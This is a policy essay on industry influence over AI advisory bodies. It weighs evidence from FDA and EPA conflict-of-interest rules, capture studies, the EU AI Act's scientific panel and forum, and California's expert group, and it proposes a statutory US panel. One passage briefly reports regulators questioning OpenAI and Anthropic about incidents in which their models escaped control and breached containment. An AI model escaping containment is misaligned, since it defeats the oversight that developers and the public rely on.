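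A 2016 European Commission decision sets a general framework for the Commission's expert groups. *Putting collective intelligence to the enforcement of the Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2023) lists transparency by default and fair representation among the decision's principles. Business held a little under half the seats in the Commission's AI group, which started work in 2018. That share alone does not show whether the Commission favoured business. A researcher would need to know who applied and whom the Commission rejected, and compare applicants with similar expertise.

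### Two changes in the rules

A rule change can be better evidence than a comparison between members, because it affects many people at once for reasons unrelated to their opinions. In 2007 Congress tightened the limits on conflict-of-interest waivers for FDA committee members. Gentilini and colleagues report that several studies found fewer conflicts among members afterwards.

The new limits did not apply to the public speakers, and studies found no similar decline in their conflicts of interest. If doctors had been working less for drug companies, or disclosing less, conflicts would probably have fallen among the speakers too. The law therefore seems to have caused part of the decline, although the FDA had also been tightening its own procedures.

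A change in approval rates after 2007 would be weak evidence of whether the advice improved, because the committees considered different drugs than before and the FDA asked them for fewer votes. The stricter rules also made it harder for the agency to fill its committees, according to Citeline's *Conflict Over Conflicts*, and Congress relaxed the limits in 2012.

Outsiders still cannot fully judge how the FDA screens advisers for conflicts of interest. In March 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, called for more transparency about the FDA's policies for deciding what counts as a conflict (GAO's *FDA Advisory Committees* (2026)). The screening also affects the vote studies, which can measure only the bias that remains after the agency has excluded some people.

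In October 2017 Scott Pruitt, the head of the EPA, barred scientists who held EPA research grants from the agency's advisory committees. He argued that people who receive money from the agency cannot advise it independently. The policy did not bar scientists who worked for the companies the agency regulates. Academics depend on EPA grants far more than company scientists do, so the ban mostly affected universities. In 2019 the Government Accountability Office reported that academics' share of the EPA's Science Advisory Board had fallen by more than 20 percentage points. The agency dropped the policy in 2020 after losing in court.

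The ban is good evidence that a conflict rule can change who sits on a panel, and that its effect depends on which kind of money it covers. It is poor evidence of how such a rule affects the panel's advice, because Pruitt was also replacing members for other reasons and reversing environmental policies, and nobody can separate the ban's effect from everything else that changed. The board also mostly wrote reviews of scientific questions, which are much harder to score than a vote on a drug.

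### Interviews about AI policy

Wei and colleagues produced one of the first systematic studies of industry influence on AI policy. In January and February 2024, they held 17 anonymous interviews of 40 to 60 minutes with people who work on the subject. They showed each person a list of ways companies can influence policy and asked which ones mattered most.

| Channel of influence | Interviews that named it, out of 17 |
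|---|---|
| Setting the agenda | 15 |
| Lobbying and other direct advocacy | 13 |
| Influence through academics | 10 |
| Controlling what officials learn | 9 |
| Officials' respect for technical or social status | 7 |
| Influence through the media | 7 |

Most of the experts interviewed did not think that American policy on general-purpose AI had already been captured, though many worried about how much influence companies had. Anyone who reads only the counts could easily conclude that the experts thought the opposite.

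The sample leaned towards outsiders. Wei and colleagues found interviewees through lists of experts, web searches and referrals, and contacted nobody who worked for a developer of general-purpose models at the time. Only two of the 17 interviews were with current or former government staff, both from Congress. Companies might have described the same meetings as a chance to correct officials' mistakes. Anonymity presumably made interviewees more candid, but readers cannot check their accounts.

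The list did not include seats on government advisory bodies as a separate item. A panel member could use both agenda-setting and status, so the answers are relevant to panels, but they do not show that panels are an important route. The interviews also predate the Trump administration's appointment of its mostly corporate council of science advisers.

Even a much larger set of interviews could not show how often influence changes a policy. An expert may see a company argue for a weak rule and the government later adopt one, but not know what officials would have done if the company had said nothing. Interviews are better for learning about private dinners, withheld information and other things that leave no public record.

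### What news articles can count

Birhane and colleagues looked for their 27 patterns of corporate capture in 100 news articles. Twenty-five of the articles came from a collection that researchers had shared in a private forum. The other 75 were Reuters articles from around the time of three international AI summits between late 2023 and early 2025. Birhane's team chose these by narrowing more than 24,000 search results to 181 relevant Reuters articles and sampling across the three periods.

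The two sets of articles contained 249 instances of industry tactics, 79 in the set that researchers had collected and 170 in the Reuters sample. Lobbying appeared in 40 percent of the articles in the researchers' set but only 3 percent of those from Reuters. People moving between government and industry appeared in 24 percent of the researchers' set and 5 percent of the Reuters sample. How common a tactic seems therefore depends heavily on who picks the articles.

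The patterns were also hard to recognise. Two people read each of the 100 articles separately. They chose exactly the same patterns for only 21 articles and had none in common for 35. They then discussed their differences and kept only the patterns both accepted. This probably removed many mistakes, but another pair of readers might well have agreed on a different total.

The 249 instances are of tactics companies used, and Birhane and colleagues state that their results do not show whether those tactics affected regulation. In one of the most common groups, companies broke or stretched existing laws, such as those on copyright and privacy, rather than influencing new ones. The pattern closest to an advisory seat is direct involvement in rulemaking, but Birhane and colleagues define it as involvement without a legal mandate, so it might not include a member whom a government has lawfully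 appointed.

News articles include only what reporters noticed and editors thought worth publishing, so a quiet change to a panel's draft would not appear in them. The average Reuters article contained about two patterns in the earlier periods and about three in early 2025. Companies may have become more active, or reporters may have become more interested in what they were doing.

### The evidence in public comments

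When a federal agency plans a rule or asks for information, anyone can send it a written comment. For *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) collected 2,664 comments on 40 government proposals and requests about AI. They used AI models to identify the sources each comment cited, checked samples by hand, and compared groups after adjusting for comment length.

Comments from universities, civil society groups and government bodies contained more than twice as many citations as business comments of the same length, a surprising result if one expects companies to overwhelm officials with technical material. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses did. Trade associations cited more sources than their member companies did, mainly laws and government documents, possibly because companies leave the formal arguments to their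 associations.

All the groups cited their own work. Thirty-eight organisations, including universities and civil society groups as well as companies, accounted for 55 percent of such citations. When businesses cited their own research, 64 percent of it had not yet been peer reviewed, compared with 38 percent for universities. There were only 117 of these business citations, so Tran and colleagues treat the difference as a subject for further study.

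Counting citations is an imperfect way to measure useful knowledge, because a company can describe a problem in its own systems without citing anything, and an official may learn more from that than from 20 articles. The count also does not show whether the agency changed its rule. Tran and colleagues excluded most short comments and all proposals to which the government never responded, so their results describe fairly serious comments on fairly serious proposals.

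The findings still bear on the argument that companies should have seats because they know things others do not. In public comments, where anyone can check their claims, companies offer less documented evidence than their critics do. They may save their best information for private meetings and advisory panels, or they may not share it at all. We cannot tell which from the comments, but a government could find out by asking the industry members of its panels to put their evidence in writing.

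### What carries over to AI panels

The most reassuring finding about FDA drug committees, that removing people with industry ties changed no outcomes, applies poorly to AI advisory bodies. A small bias changes the result of a majority vote only when the vote is close, but one member can get a sentence added to a report or removed from it while the rest of the text stays the same. On the EU's expert group, a few members seem to have gotten whole passages removed by threatening to leave. FDA committees also answer questions that officials put to them, whereas members of an AI panel often choose which problems to discuss, and vote counts can't show which questions they left out.

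The finding that people with ties to several companies show no clear bias is also of limited use. A drug's approval helps its sponsor and often hurts competitors, so an adviser with ties to both has interests that partly cancel out. The same is true of an investor with stakes in ten rival AI companies when a panel discusses a contract for one of them. But if the panel discusses whether AI companies should be liable for harm, all ten investments give the investor the same interest. For advice of this kind, Lurie and colleagues asked a more useful question than the FDA did, because a tie to any one company may make people friendlier to the whole industry.

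Financial interests on the drug committees were also much smaller than those of the executives and founders on AI panels. Ackerley and colleagues found that 83 percent of the consulting ties they recorded were worth $10,000 or less. Only two of nearly 250 investments were worth more than $100,000, the level above which the FDA normally excluded people. Most drug committee members were academics with some outside income, and industry representatives had no vote, whereas executives and founders usually take part in AI panels as full members. Their interests probably affect them at least as much, but studies of drug committees cannot measure the difference.

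The broader lesson, that the kind of tie matters, is more likely to hold. An adviser who depends on one company probably deserves more suspicion than one who has done small jobs for many, at least when the advice affects that company differently from its rivals. Experience after 2007 also suggests that governments can reduce conflicts of interest on technical committees if the law requires them to try, though they may then struggle to fill the seats.

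Repeating the vote studies on an AI panel would require a record of each member's position, public information about members' finances, and enough members without industry ties to form a comparison group. The FDA's committees meet all three requirements. On the President's current science council, members' finances appear to be confidential, and there may be no suitable comparison group for the executives, since even the only academic co-founded a company.

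## Safeguards for advice on frontier AI

Drug regulators can choose from thousands of doctors and can often find one with no ties to the company whose product is under review. Governments have far less choice of advisers on frontier AI, because a few companies hold much of the knowledge and decide how much of it to release. In February 2023, for example, Microsoft's Bing Chat sometimes produced threats against its users. According to *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Microsoft patched the problem but never published a report on the technical and organisational choices behind it.

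Many experts outside the AI companies own shares in them or have received funding from them. Conflict-of-interest law does little about these ties, because advice on frontier AI is often too broad for the law to apply. The advice is also urgent. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) estimated that AI agents could reliably do some programming tasks that take a person half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. A government that spends a year looking for advisers without such ties may end up asking them about obsolete models. Each safeguard therefore has to be worth the expertise and time that governments lose by using it.

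### Disclosure and recusal

Publishing members' financial interests is the cheapest safeguard. The European Food Safety Authority publishes declarations in which experts list each outside interest, its share of their annual earnings, and whether it involves a close relative (EFSA, 2026). They also tick a box to say whether they think they have a conflict. The share of earnings shows how far an adviser depends on one company. But a percentage can hide a very large sum, as it did in David Sacks's waiver, so an AI panel should publish amounts too.

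Advisers' declarations also need to be checked. In *Reforming the Federal Advisory Committee Landscape*, the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) recommends checking advisers on drugs and devices against Open Payments, a federal database of what medical companies pay doctors and hospitals. No such database covers AI companies' payments to researchers, so an incomplete declaration would be harder to catch. FAS also wants agencies to publish the circumstances in which they grant waivers.

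Disclosure would have mattered most at NSCAI. If Eric Schmidt's 38-page disclosure form had been public in 2019, reporters could have compared his investments with the commission's proposals while the proposals could still be changed. But disclosure would not have changed his incentives, and it might have made his advice worse. In a 2005 experiment by Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore, people guessed the value of a jar of coins with help from advisers who earned more if the guess was too high. The advisers exaggerated more when they had to disclose this incentive, and the guessers did not discount the advice enough to make up for it. Disclosure is therefore more useful to reporters and courts than to the other members of a panel.

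A stronger safeguard would extend recusal to broad policy. FACA has a similar rule for the committees of the National Academies, which are exempt from most of the act. The Academies may not appoint anyone with a conflict relevant to a committee's work unless the conflict is unavoidable and they disclose it promptly. This test applies whether the committee's work concerns one company or the whole economy. Under such a rule, an adviser with $10 million of chip shares could not push for a national research programme that would raise the shares' value.

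The rule would not fix a panel whose members have already been appointed. Ten of the 13 people named to the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) in March 2026 have a direct stake in AI. If all ten were recused from the council's report on AI risk, only an agricultural technology executive, a cryptocurrency founder and a quantum physicist would be left to write it. Officials need to apply the test when they choose members, and keep recusal for the few conflicts they could not avoid.

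### Seats and testimony

A cap on industry seats is easy to understand and enforce. If companies could hold at most a third of the seats, President Trump could have given them only four of those 13 PCAST seats instead of 12. President Biden's council would have met the limit, so a cap would not have to exclude companies' best scientists. FAS proposes that Congress write a standard mix of expertise and limits on representation into FACA.

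The cap would have done less at NSCAI, where it would have removed perhaps one industry member and left Schmidt as chair. A cap should therefore come with a rule that the chair has no stake in the industry. The cap should also count any member who owns a stake in the industry, or officials could fill the academic seats with professors who have founded AI companies.

Governments can also hear from companies without giving them seats. In April 2025 Marty Makary, the commissioner of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), announced that employees of companies the agency regulates would no longer sit on its advisory committees, except where the law requires an industry representative, as it does on medical device committees. Company employees could still attend meetings and give their views like anyone else.

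The policy took seats away from companies but probably made little difference to the committees' votes, because industry representatives had never been allowed to vote. It did not cover the academics and doctors who consult for companies. In the same year, the FDA took advice on antidepressants and menopause treatments from panels of experts it had picked outside the committee system, so it could still choose advisers who agreed with it.

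The FDA can manage without company employees on its committees because companies must submit their trial data to get a drug approved. American frontier AI developers mostly choose what to show the government, so a panel that hears from them only as witnesses may learn less than one that includes them as members, unless it can require them to answer questions.

Witnesses also leave before the drafting starts. The simplest remedy is to let companies comment in writing on a nearly finished draft and to publish the comments. The Federal Reserve's AI task force would have lost almost nothing by this approach. Marc Andreessen gave his views on regulation in a conference speech. He could have given them to the task force as a witness, and a labour economist could have had his seat.

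### Drafts, dissents and staff

A public record of the drafting would have helped most in Brussels, where the evidence on who removed the European expert group's "red lines" comes from two members who lost the argument. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, whose reports summarise climate science for governments, publishes its drafts, the reviewers' comments and the authors' replies once a report is finished. If the European group had done this, the public could have read who wanted the word "non-negotiable" removed and why, and a company that expected its request to be published might not have made it.

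Waiting until the end of a panel's work to publish protects some candour, since members can change their minds in private. But outsiders then cannot object in time to influence the advice. A panel could publish one full draft for comment midway and release the detailed record after it finishes.

Dissents are another way to show who wanted what. The commission that Congress set up to investigate the 2008 financial crisis published two dissents with its 2011 report, signed by four of its ten members. This made the report easier to dismiss as partisan, but readers could see where the commissioners disagreed. A right to dissent is not enough, because no member of the European group used theirs. It would be better to record every member's vote on every recommendation, so that members can disagree without having to write a dissent.

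Having independent staff write the first draft protects it from industry influence. The European Commission's ethics advisers divide the work in this way, according to the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence*, with one body gathering and analysing knowledge and a separate group of experts making the recommendations. The division takes money and time but loses hardly any expertise, because the staff can consult anyone.

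At NSCAI, independent staff would have reduced the Pentagon's influence more than the companies', because some of the drafters were on loan from government departments. Independent staff would also need protection from job offers by panel members. The private organization Schmidt set up to succeed the commission hired at least a dozen of the commission's staff. A rule barring members from employing the panel's staff for two years would address this.

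### Limits on investing

Governments could also require members to sell their AI investments before they start and to buy no more until some time after they leave. Governments have applied such rules mainly to their own officials. The FDA bars many of its employees from owning shares in companies it regulates, but this ban does not cover the special government employees on its advisory committees. In 2022 the Federal Reserve banned its senior officials from buying individual shares, after criticism of their trading during the pandemic.

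A ban during service would have forced Schmidt to choose between chairing the commission and investing in Rebellion Defense. It would also have made Sacks's AI waiver largely unnecessary, since he would have had few AI interests left for it to cover. A ban after service would stop a member from recommending a new market for military AI, resigning, and investing in it right away. Two years would be long enough for the public to learn what the panel recommended and for other investors to act on it.

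This safeguard excludes more expertise than the others. Founders often cannot sell shares in a private company, and many engineers at frontier developers receive much of their pay in such shares. Those who can sell may face a large tax bill. Regular officials who have to sell an investment can postpone the tax on their gains by putting the money into government bonds or diversified funds, but the law excludes special government employees. Congress could extend that relief to advisers, which would bring in some people who could sell but are put off by the tax. Experts who still cannot or will not sell could testify instead of serving as advisers.

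### Europe's scientific panel and advisory forum

The EU's AI Act creates one body to give scientific advice and another to represent interests. The European Commission appointed the members of both on June 1, 2026.

| | Scientific panel | Advisory forum |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 60 experts | 174 appointed members and five permanent ones |
| Whom members speak for | Themselves | Industry, civil society, academia and other groups |
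| Staff of AI providers | Excluded | Allowed |
| Main membership rule | Independence from AI providers | Balance between commercial and non-commercial interests |
| Main task | Advice on general-purpose models and warnings about their risks | Opinions on how to apply the act, when officials ask |
| What the public sees | Members' CVs and declarations, most opinions, conclusions of hearings | An annual report |

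The panel's most important feature is how it gets information. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025), a member in charge of a task can ask for information from a model's developer if a third of the panel agrees. The Commission's AI Office, which enforces the act, decides whether the request is necessary and proportionate. If the office approves, the Commission sends the developer a formal request, and only the members working on the task see the answer. A majority of the panel can also issue an alert about a dangerous model. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), an alert lets the AI Office demand documents, test the model and request changes to it.

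These powers weaken the main argument for giving companies seats, because officials can obtain knowledge from a company without making it an adviser. After a special meeting in October 2026, the panel helped the AI Office use these powers by contributing questions to its requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about recent incidents in which their models escaped control. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* reports that the companies had to list every case in which a model had breached containment and explain what they had changed since. It is not yet known how much the companies will reveal.

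#### How independent the panel is

The regulation defines independence narrowly. Experts may not work for an AI provider or have a contract with one that could affect their judgement. They must declare other interests, including those of close relatives, but the regulation does not expressly forbid owning shares. An earlier draft required experts to have no conflicts of interest, according to LexisNexis' *EU AI Act secondary legislation* (2025). The Commission was probably right to drop that requirement, because it might have excluded most people who understand frontier models. But the Commission could have banned experts from owning shares in frontier developers, since most academics could do without them.

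The definition also leaves a gap for employees of testing firms. If a developer pays a firm to test its models, the contract is with the firm rather than its employees, so an employee might qualify. The Commission can still consider such ties when it assigns tasks.

The panel depends on the officials it advises, because the AI Office and the Commission's research centre provide its secretariat, which also manages conflicts of interest. At least four-fifths of its 60 members must come from the EU or from Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway, so at most 12 can come from elsewhere, although most frontier developers are American. The panel still attracted well-known specialists. The University of Cambridge names three of its current researchers as members, including the chair, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh. The members accepted their seats knowing that their declarations would be public, which suggests that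 disclosure does not drive most academics away.

#### How balanced the forum is

The act requires the forum's membership to be balanced between commercial and non-commercial interests and, among companies, between small and large ones. *Four things to know about the EU AI Act Advisory Forum*, by ECNL, a European group that supports non-profit organisations, counts only 36 representatives of registered non-profits among the 174 appointed members, about a fifth. Companies do not necessarily have a majority, because universities are also non-commercial. But some trade associations are registered as non-profits, so public interest groups could hold fewer than 36 seats.

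The forum elected two chairs in November 2026. According to the European Commission's *The AI Act Advisory Forum holds its second meeting*, Laura Lázaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy and Technology represents the non-commercial members, and an executive of the Portuguese company Starkdata represents the commercial members. This arrangement is better than a single chair from industry, and it stops companies from using a larger share of seats to take both posts.

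Careful selection was slow, and the Commission appointed no one to either body until almost nine months after applications closed in September 2025. Civil society groups complained that officials kept discussing the act with companies in the meantime, according to CADE's *Civil society urges EU AI Office to establish Advisory Forum*. Such a delay can help companies more than a few extra seats would, because they have other ways to reach officials and a small charity may not.

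Officials can also seek advice outside both bodies. In the same week as the appointments, Commission president Ursula von der Leyen chose Jim Hagemann Snabe, the chair of Siemens, to advise on industrial uses of AI (Haeck, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s AI pick triggers conflict-of-interest criticism*). Siemens had helped to roll back the AI Act weeks earlier (Stan, 2026, *Von der Leyen's AI envoy pick draws conflict-of-interest fire*). Neither the panel's rule on independence nor the forum's rule on balance covers a personal adviser.

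### The International AI Safety Report

Governments can also separate science from interests by asking scientists only for evidence. At the 2023 Bletchley Park summit, governments commissioned the *International AI Safety Report*, which makes no policy recommendations. Its second edition came out in February 2026. Yoshua Bengio chairs a team of more than 30 writers, mostly from universities and research organisations. Experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international bodies comment on the draft, as do companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. The writers decide which comments to accept and what goes into the report.

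Companies can therefore correct technical mistakes but cannot block a sentence by threatening to leave. This would probably have protected the red lines in Brussels from at least one kind of pressure. It would also have prevented two ethicists from forcing out the section on long-term risks. The new report has a section on loss of control.

The writers still have to choose what to cover, and that choice can matter as much as a recommendation. The second edition covers only risks from the most capable models. It leaves out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects, which the first edition covered, partly because a separate United Nations panel has a broader remit. But copyright is one of the subjects on which AI companies have the most to lose, and a government that relied on this report alone would not read about it.

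The list of contributors does not fully show their interests. It identifies Gaël Varoquaux, a senior adviser, only as a member of the French research institute Inria. According to *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Varoquaux was one of five authors who had left company ties out of an earlier policy proposal. The list also places Nasscom, the trade association of India's software industry, under civil society. The companies' comments on the draft do not appear to be public. These faults are small for a report of this size, and its organisers could fix them easily.

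A report without recommendations also leaves others to decide how to respond to the evidence, which is the most contested part of the work. Companies that cannot influence the report's summary of the evidence can still press officials about the response. The report is therefore a good starting point for an advisory panel but cannot replace one.

### California's expert group

California has tested whether an advisory group can give useful advice when one of its leaders co-founded an AI company. In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill on the safety of frontier models, and asked a group of experts to propose a better approach. Its leaders were Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute. Li had co-founded World Labs, a start-up that builds AI models of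 three-dimensional spaces, and had publicly opposed SB 1047.

The group published a draft report in March 2025, took public comments, and finished the report in June. It recommended that developers disclose more about their safety practices and report serious incidents, that outsiders assess the risks, and that the state protect whistleblowers. State senator Scott Wiener, who had written the vetoed bill, then expanded a new bill, SB 53, to follow the group's advice. Newsom signed it in September 2025. The law requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents, and it protects employees who raise concerns.

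Few advisory groups have had their ideas adopted so quickly, but most of the ideas were not new. SB 1047 had already included safety plans, incident reports, outside audits and whistleblower protections. The group contributed by making some of these acceptable to a governor who had rejected them nine months earlier.

There is little sign that Li's company shaped the result. SB 53 puts its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which spares start-ups, but the group had been sceptical of rules that depend on a developer's size. The group also supported outside assessments, and it was the legislature that left mandatory audits out of the final law. A panel with no company founders would probably have recommended much the same.

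A strict ban on AI investments would have kept Li out unless she gave up her stake. Without her, the group would have lacked one of the best-known scientists in the field, and perhaps some of its influence with Newsom. It could have consulted her as a witness, but an endorsement from someone who had opposed the first bill probably made the second easier for Newsom to sign. This is the strongest argument for allowing an occasional exception, provided the conflict is public and the group's other leaders do not share it.

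### Expertise inside government

Governments would need outside advisers less if they employed more people who could test models. Wei and colleagues recommend building technical expertise in government and civil society, and providing non-industry funding for AI research. Such staff would have helped officials in Ottawa, who had to find the weak arguments in more than two dozen memos on their own. Government testers can also check a company's claim that a safety rule is unworkable, which a panel of part-time advisers usually cannot do.

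The obstacles are funding and pay. The American testing centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The EU's evaluation unit had 36 staff when its new enforcement powers were about to begin, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). Frontier developers can hire many more people and pay them far more. If a government depends on companies' expertise and equipment to enforce its rules, the companies may gain influence over those rules. CircleID's *Researchers Warn EU AI Rules Are Deepening Reliance on Big Tech* describes this danger in Europe.

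Government staff are also exposed to political pressure. The White House has asked the Commerce Department's testing staff to report to it informally. In October 2026, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three senior officials would move there and answer to Michael Kratsios and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. Kratsios also co-chairs PCAST, so he would oversee both a council made up mostly of technology executives and the staff best placed to check its members' claims.

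This arrangement might help the centre. Some people argue that being closer to the President could bring it more attention and perhaps more money, according to an Associated Press report on ABC News. The centre also badly needs stable leadership. The government hired and fired a director within days in April, and the next one resigned after a few months. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the centre more money, so at least one large developer does not want it to be weak.

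The centre used to publish reports on how safely some AI systems performed, but it suddenly stopped. In August, members of Congress began asking why. The lack of reports is more worrying than the centre's place in government, because outsiders cannot tell whether officials have softened a finding to please a company or the President, and no advisory panel can use the results. A fixed term for the director and a legal duty to publish would protect the centre better than moving it back to the Commerce Department, whose head also serves at the President's pleasure.

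In-house experts can replace company members as a source of facts about models. They are less suited to deciding how much risk the public should accept or who should pay for accidents, decisions that also require input from people outside the government.

### A design for a 15-member panel

If Congress wants a permanent panel to advise it and the President on frontier AI, it should create the panel by statute, because a president can abolish other committees at will. In February 2025 the General Services Administration ended its Open Government committee, which was less than a year old, and gave the members no detailed explanation, according to POGO's *Federal Advisory Committees*, a letter by one of those members.

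The panel would have 15 voting members. Each party's leaders in Congress would choose seven, and those 14 would choose the 15th, who would serve as chair.

| Seats | Who holds them | What they add |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Researchers who study or test frontier models | Knowledge of what models can do |
| 2 | People who left a frontier developer at least a year ago | Knowledge of how companies work |
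| 3 | Specialists in cybersecurity, biosecurity and critical infrastructure | Knowledge of what could go wrong |
| 3 | An economist, a liability lawyer and a civil liberties lawyer | Knowledge of costs and remedies |
| 2 | A union representative and a consumer representative | The views of people the advice affects |

Members could not work for an AI, chip or cloud company, or own shares in one except through a diversified fund. The ban on shares would continue for two years after they left, and Congress would let them postpone the tax on any shares they sold. Their financial declarations would be public. The panel could grant an exception for one member at a time, by a published vote of at least ten members, but never for the chair.

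Companies might argue that a panel without them breaks FACA's balance requirement, since its advice affects them directly. Congress can settle that in the statute by exempting the panel and giving companies a right to testify and to comment on drafts.

A full-time staff of 25 would write the drafts. If each employee cost $250,000 a year including overheads, the total would be $6.25 million a year, well over half of what the government now spends on its testing centre. Unless Congress provided new money, funding the panel would weaken the centre whose results it needs.

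A report would take 17 weeks, about as long as the 120 days that the White House's Super Intelligence Force has for its work.

1. In the first week, the members agree on questions for the companies. The statute requires developers to answer them.
2. The companies have three weeks to reply, and the testing centre checks the replies against its own results.
3. The panel spends three weeks hearing witnesses, in closed session only when they discuss secrets or dangerous details.
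4. The staff take three weeks to write a draft, which the panel publishes.
5. Anyone can comment for four weeks.
6. The members take three weeks to revise the text. They vote by name on each recommendation, and eight votes are enough to pass it.

The panel then publishes the comments, its replies, any dissents and a reason for each important deletion. The President has 90 days to publicly accept or reject each recommendation.

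Suppose the draft recommends that outsiders test every model above a certain size before its release. One developer comments that the limit would also cover hospital software that cannot do anything dangerous, and supplies test results. The staff confirm the results, and the panel raises the limit. Another developer wants "must" changed to "should" but gives no evidence. The panel can refuse without fearing that the company will resign, because the company has no seat on the panel. If the panel makes the change, everyone can see who asked for it.

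The panel would still lack some expertise. The two former employees would know their old company's models as they were a year ago, and the field changes quickly. The power to demand answers makes up for part of this, but the panel can only ask about dangers it has thought of. It could reduce the gap by letting companies' engineers report problems to its staff in confidence.

The most serious objection is that the people in power could ignore such a panel and take advice from the companies instead. Mark Zuckerberg did not need a seat on PCAST to talk to Trump at dinner, and AI companies read the government's testing framework while the public could not. Excluding executives from the panel might move their influence to private meetings, where FACA requires no minutes and nobody has to answer an economist or a union official. The panel might also have less influence without famous members, since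 Schmidt's name was one reason officials read NSCAI's report.

Congress could require officials to publish a list of their meetings with frontier developers on any subject the panel is considering. The duty to answer each recommendation would make it harder to ignore the panel quietly. Neither requirement would oblige a president to follow the panel's advice. The panel would be most useful to Congress, which has few AI experts of its own. If the President rejected a recommendation, Congress could turn it into law, but it would need the President's signature or enough votes to override a veto.
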